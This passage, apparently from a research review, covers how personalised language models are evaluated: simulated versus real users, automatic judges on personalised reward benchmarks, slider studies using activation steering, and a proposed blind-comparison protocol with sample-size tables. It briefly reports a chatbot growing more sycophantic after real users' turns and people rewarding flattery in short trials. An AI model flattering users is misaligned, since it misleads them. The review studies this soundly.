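The simulated conversations are harder to fix. Simulated users tended towards general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real users also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They were more sycophantic towards the chatbot, scoring 3.41 out of 10 against 1.18 for real people. The chatbot tended to become more sycophantic in the turn after a real person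 did, but less sycophantic after a simulated user did. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators are more sophisticated than theirs, but many of the results on merging and decoding rely on judges no more elaborate than the simulator they used.

### What an automatic judge needs to know

A judge can fail because it can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion, or because it doesn't know the user's criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides data that help separate these two causes. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of about five things that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators scored the first kind between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the second kind below 1.5.

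No reward model or language-model judge picked the right answer more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues told the judges nothing about the user, so this figure does not show a failure to personalise. When they gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

The 76% mostly reflects how much one user's wishes overlap with what anybody would want. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so a judge could use general quality to help tell them apart. The best judge was also the model that had written the answers, which may have helped it.

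Giving the judges a user's past questions instead of the criteria made them less accurate on average. Training a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria worked better, and often made the judges more accurate than they were with no history.

Automatic judges therefore suit the control test. A good judge can usually tell whether an answer is more concise or covers a listed point, at least when the answers differ as much as these do. Answers from merges at weights of 0.5 and 0.7 may differ much less. For the preference test, the judge would also need to know what the user cares about and how much, which the weights are supposed to capture. A judge that checks answers against the weights can't detect that the weights are wrong.

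*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on choices that real users had made. Its benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, covers 131 users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. On the PRISM choices, Llama judges with no information about the user picked the response the user preferred 52% to 54% of the time. SynthesizeMe, which infers a written persona from a user's earlier choices and adds some of those choices as examples, raised the best result to 58%.

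A single reward model trained on everybody's choices did better, scoring 62% to 64% on PRISM and 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena. It beat three earlier personalised reward models at every size tested. Adding personas to it changed the results by between −2.5 and +1.4 percentage points, all within the margin of error. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the single model was trained on the full datasets. Ryan and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, which pushes such judges' scores towards 50%.

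They also compared the personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest Llama model, GPT-4o-mini rated a persona a strong match for its own user's statement 56% of the time, and for a random user's statement about 46% of the time. The personas may be poor summaries, or people's choices may only loosely reflect their stated wishes. If choices and statements diverge, weights inferred from choices and weights set on a slider will lead to different answers for the same person.

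Ma and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy only roughly predicted the quality of the answers it led to. They used six reward models to select among a small policy's answers or to train the policy, then had a language model check the resulting answers against each user's criteria. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on their benchmark led to the second-best answers with both methods.

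### Two studies with sliders

In two small studies, people moved a slider and then used the model at that setting. Both studies used activation steering rather than model merging. Activation steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a vector, multiplied by the slider's value, to its internal state as it generates text.

In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026), 14 people used Gemma 2 9B to plan things like gifts and holidays. They first rated their own taste on each dimension, such as budget to luxury. They then used four versions of the chatbot: one with a slider for the strength of each preference, one that set the strength by asking them to choose between answers, one that adjusted it from their reactions, and one with prompting only. The researchers measured the taste an answer expressed by comparing its wording with Yelp reviews of, for example,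 cheap and expensive places.

| Version | Correlation of setting with answers | Correlation of user's own taste with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choosing between answers | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Adjusting from reactions | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| All three steered versions | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting only | – | 0.11 |

The first column tests how well the setting controls the answers, and the slider does moderately well. The second is closer to measuring what users prefer, but the version that scored best on it gave answers almost unrelated to its setting. One participant's calibration ended far towards budget, but they then kept asking for designer options. In such a case, the answers can match the user because the user's requests overrode a bad setting.

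The published significance levels for these correlations make sense only if every answer counts as a separate observation. With one observation for each of the 14 people, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about 0.1. Participants' satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the steered versions and prompting. Everyone rated a steered version highest, but six people favoured one version, five another and three the third, so no single way of setting the strength suited everyone.

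For each writing task, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) samples 30 drafts from a language model, finds the directions in which the model's internal states vary most, and turns them into sliders labelled with words such as "formality" or "urgency". Sixteen people revised texts with these sliders and, separately, by prompting the same 4-billion-parameter model.

The sliders clearly saved effort. Tasks took 3.2 minutes with them and 5.7 with prompting, and the median effort rating fell from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale. Fifteen participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, so a list of objectives fixed in advance may leave out changes users would want once they saw them. But participants weren't reliably better at matching the text to what they had in mind when they used the sliders. Eleven preferred the sliders overall and five preferred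 prompting, a difference that could be due to chance, and they split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. Mallavarapu and Gu had told participants to rely on the sliders in the slider condition. Several wanted to use both tools together.

Participants in both studies knew which interface they were using, and none of them compared answers at their own setting with answers at another person's. The results are about the experience of having a slider, which people may value even if a different setting would have given them better answers.

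### A protocol for the preference test

A direct test would need no new technology. It could run as follows:

1. Set the weights. Each participant sets weights, or makes choices from which a system infers them, and then writes fresh prompts for the test.
2. Write four answers to each prompt: one at the participant's own weights, one at another participant's weights, one at equal weights, and one from a single policy trained on everybody's pooled choices.
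3. Compare them blind. The participant sees the answer at their own weights beside one of the others, in random order, and says which they prefer or that they can't choose.
4. Repeat some pairs a few days later, with the sides swapped, to measure how consistent each person is.

The most important comparison is between answers produced with a user's own weights and answers produced with another user's, because the same system writes both. It works best if participants are paired and each person's weights produce the other's alternative answers. Suppose Ana's weights lead to longer answers than Ben's, and both of them pick the longer answer 70% of the time. Ana then prefers the answers from her own weights 70% of the time and Ben prefers those from his 30% of the time, so the average is 50%. The average can rise above 50% only if the weights match the preferences of the people they belong to.

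The equal-weights comparison shows whether setting weights is worth the effort. The comparison with the pooled policy shows whether the whole system beats that simpler product. In PRISM-X, the personal model scored only 51% on this second comparison.

Two users with similar weights will get nearly identical answers, which wastes comparisons. *From Weights to Words* (2026) studied inferred preferences with about 450 participants for moral dilemmas and another 450 for films. It had people judge predictions only on pairs where the two models disagreed. The same selection would help here, provided the researchers report how many prompts they discarded. Otherwise the win rate will overstate the benefit in everyday use.

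*FSPO* (2025), which also tested personalised answers on recruited participants, warns that length, format and the number of viewpoints in an answer can skew judgements. It is better to record these features and check how much of the result they explain than to force all answers to the same length, which would be a mistake if brevity is one of the objectives.

The number of comparisons depends heavily on the size of the effect. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate at the usual 5% significance level, if all comparisons are independent:

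| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 85 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

PRISM-X had roughly 2,000 trials, far too few to distinguish 51% from 50%. Most of the human evaluations of merging and steering had too few trials to distinguish even 55% from 50%.

Ties increase the number of judgements needed. In the memory experiment described earlier, people called about a fifth of pairs equal, which would raise the total from 780 to about 970. Judgements by the same person also tend to agree, so collecting m judgements per person multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. In PRISM-X, ρ for how often a person chose the prompted model was about 0.06 after the first answer and 0.17 after a full conversation. At ten judgements per person, a study would need between 150 and 250 people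 for each of the three comparisons, or the same people could make 30 judgements each to cover all three.

If people pick their real favourite 80% of the time, as the three-day repeats of pairs in that experiment suggested, then users who picked the answer produced by their own weights 55% of the time actually preferred it about 58% of the time.

Researchers should run the reward and control tests on the same answers so they can tell what caused a failure. If the answers score poorly on the weighted reward, the problem is in the merging or decoding. If they score well but don't contain more of what the user asked for, the problem is in the reward models. If the answers pass both tests but users still prefer those produced with someone else's weights, their own weights don't describe their taste. Because people reward flattery in short trials, a sample of participants should use their own weights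 for several weeks and then judge again.
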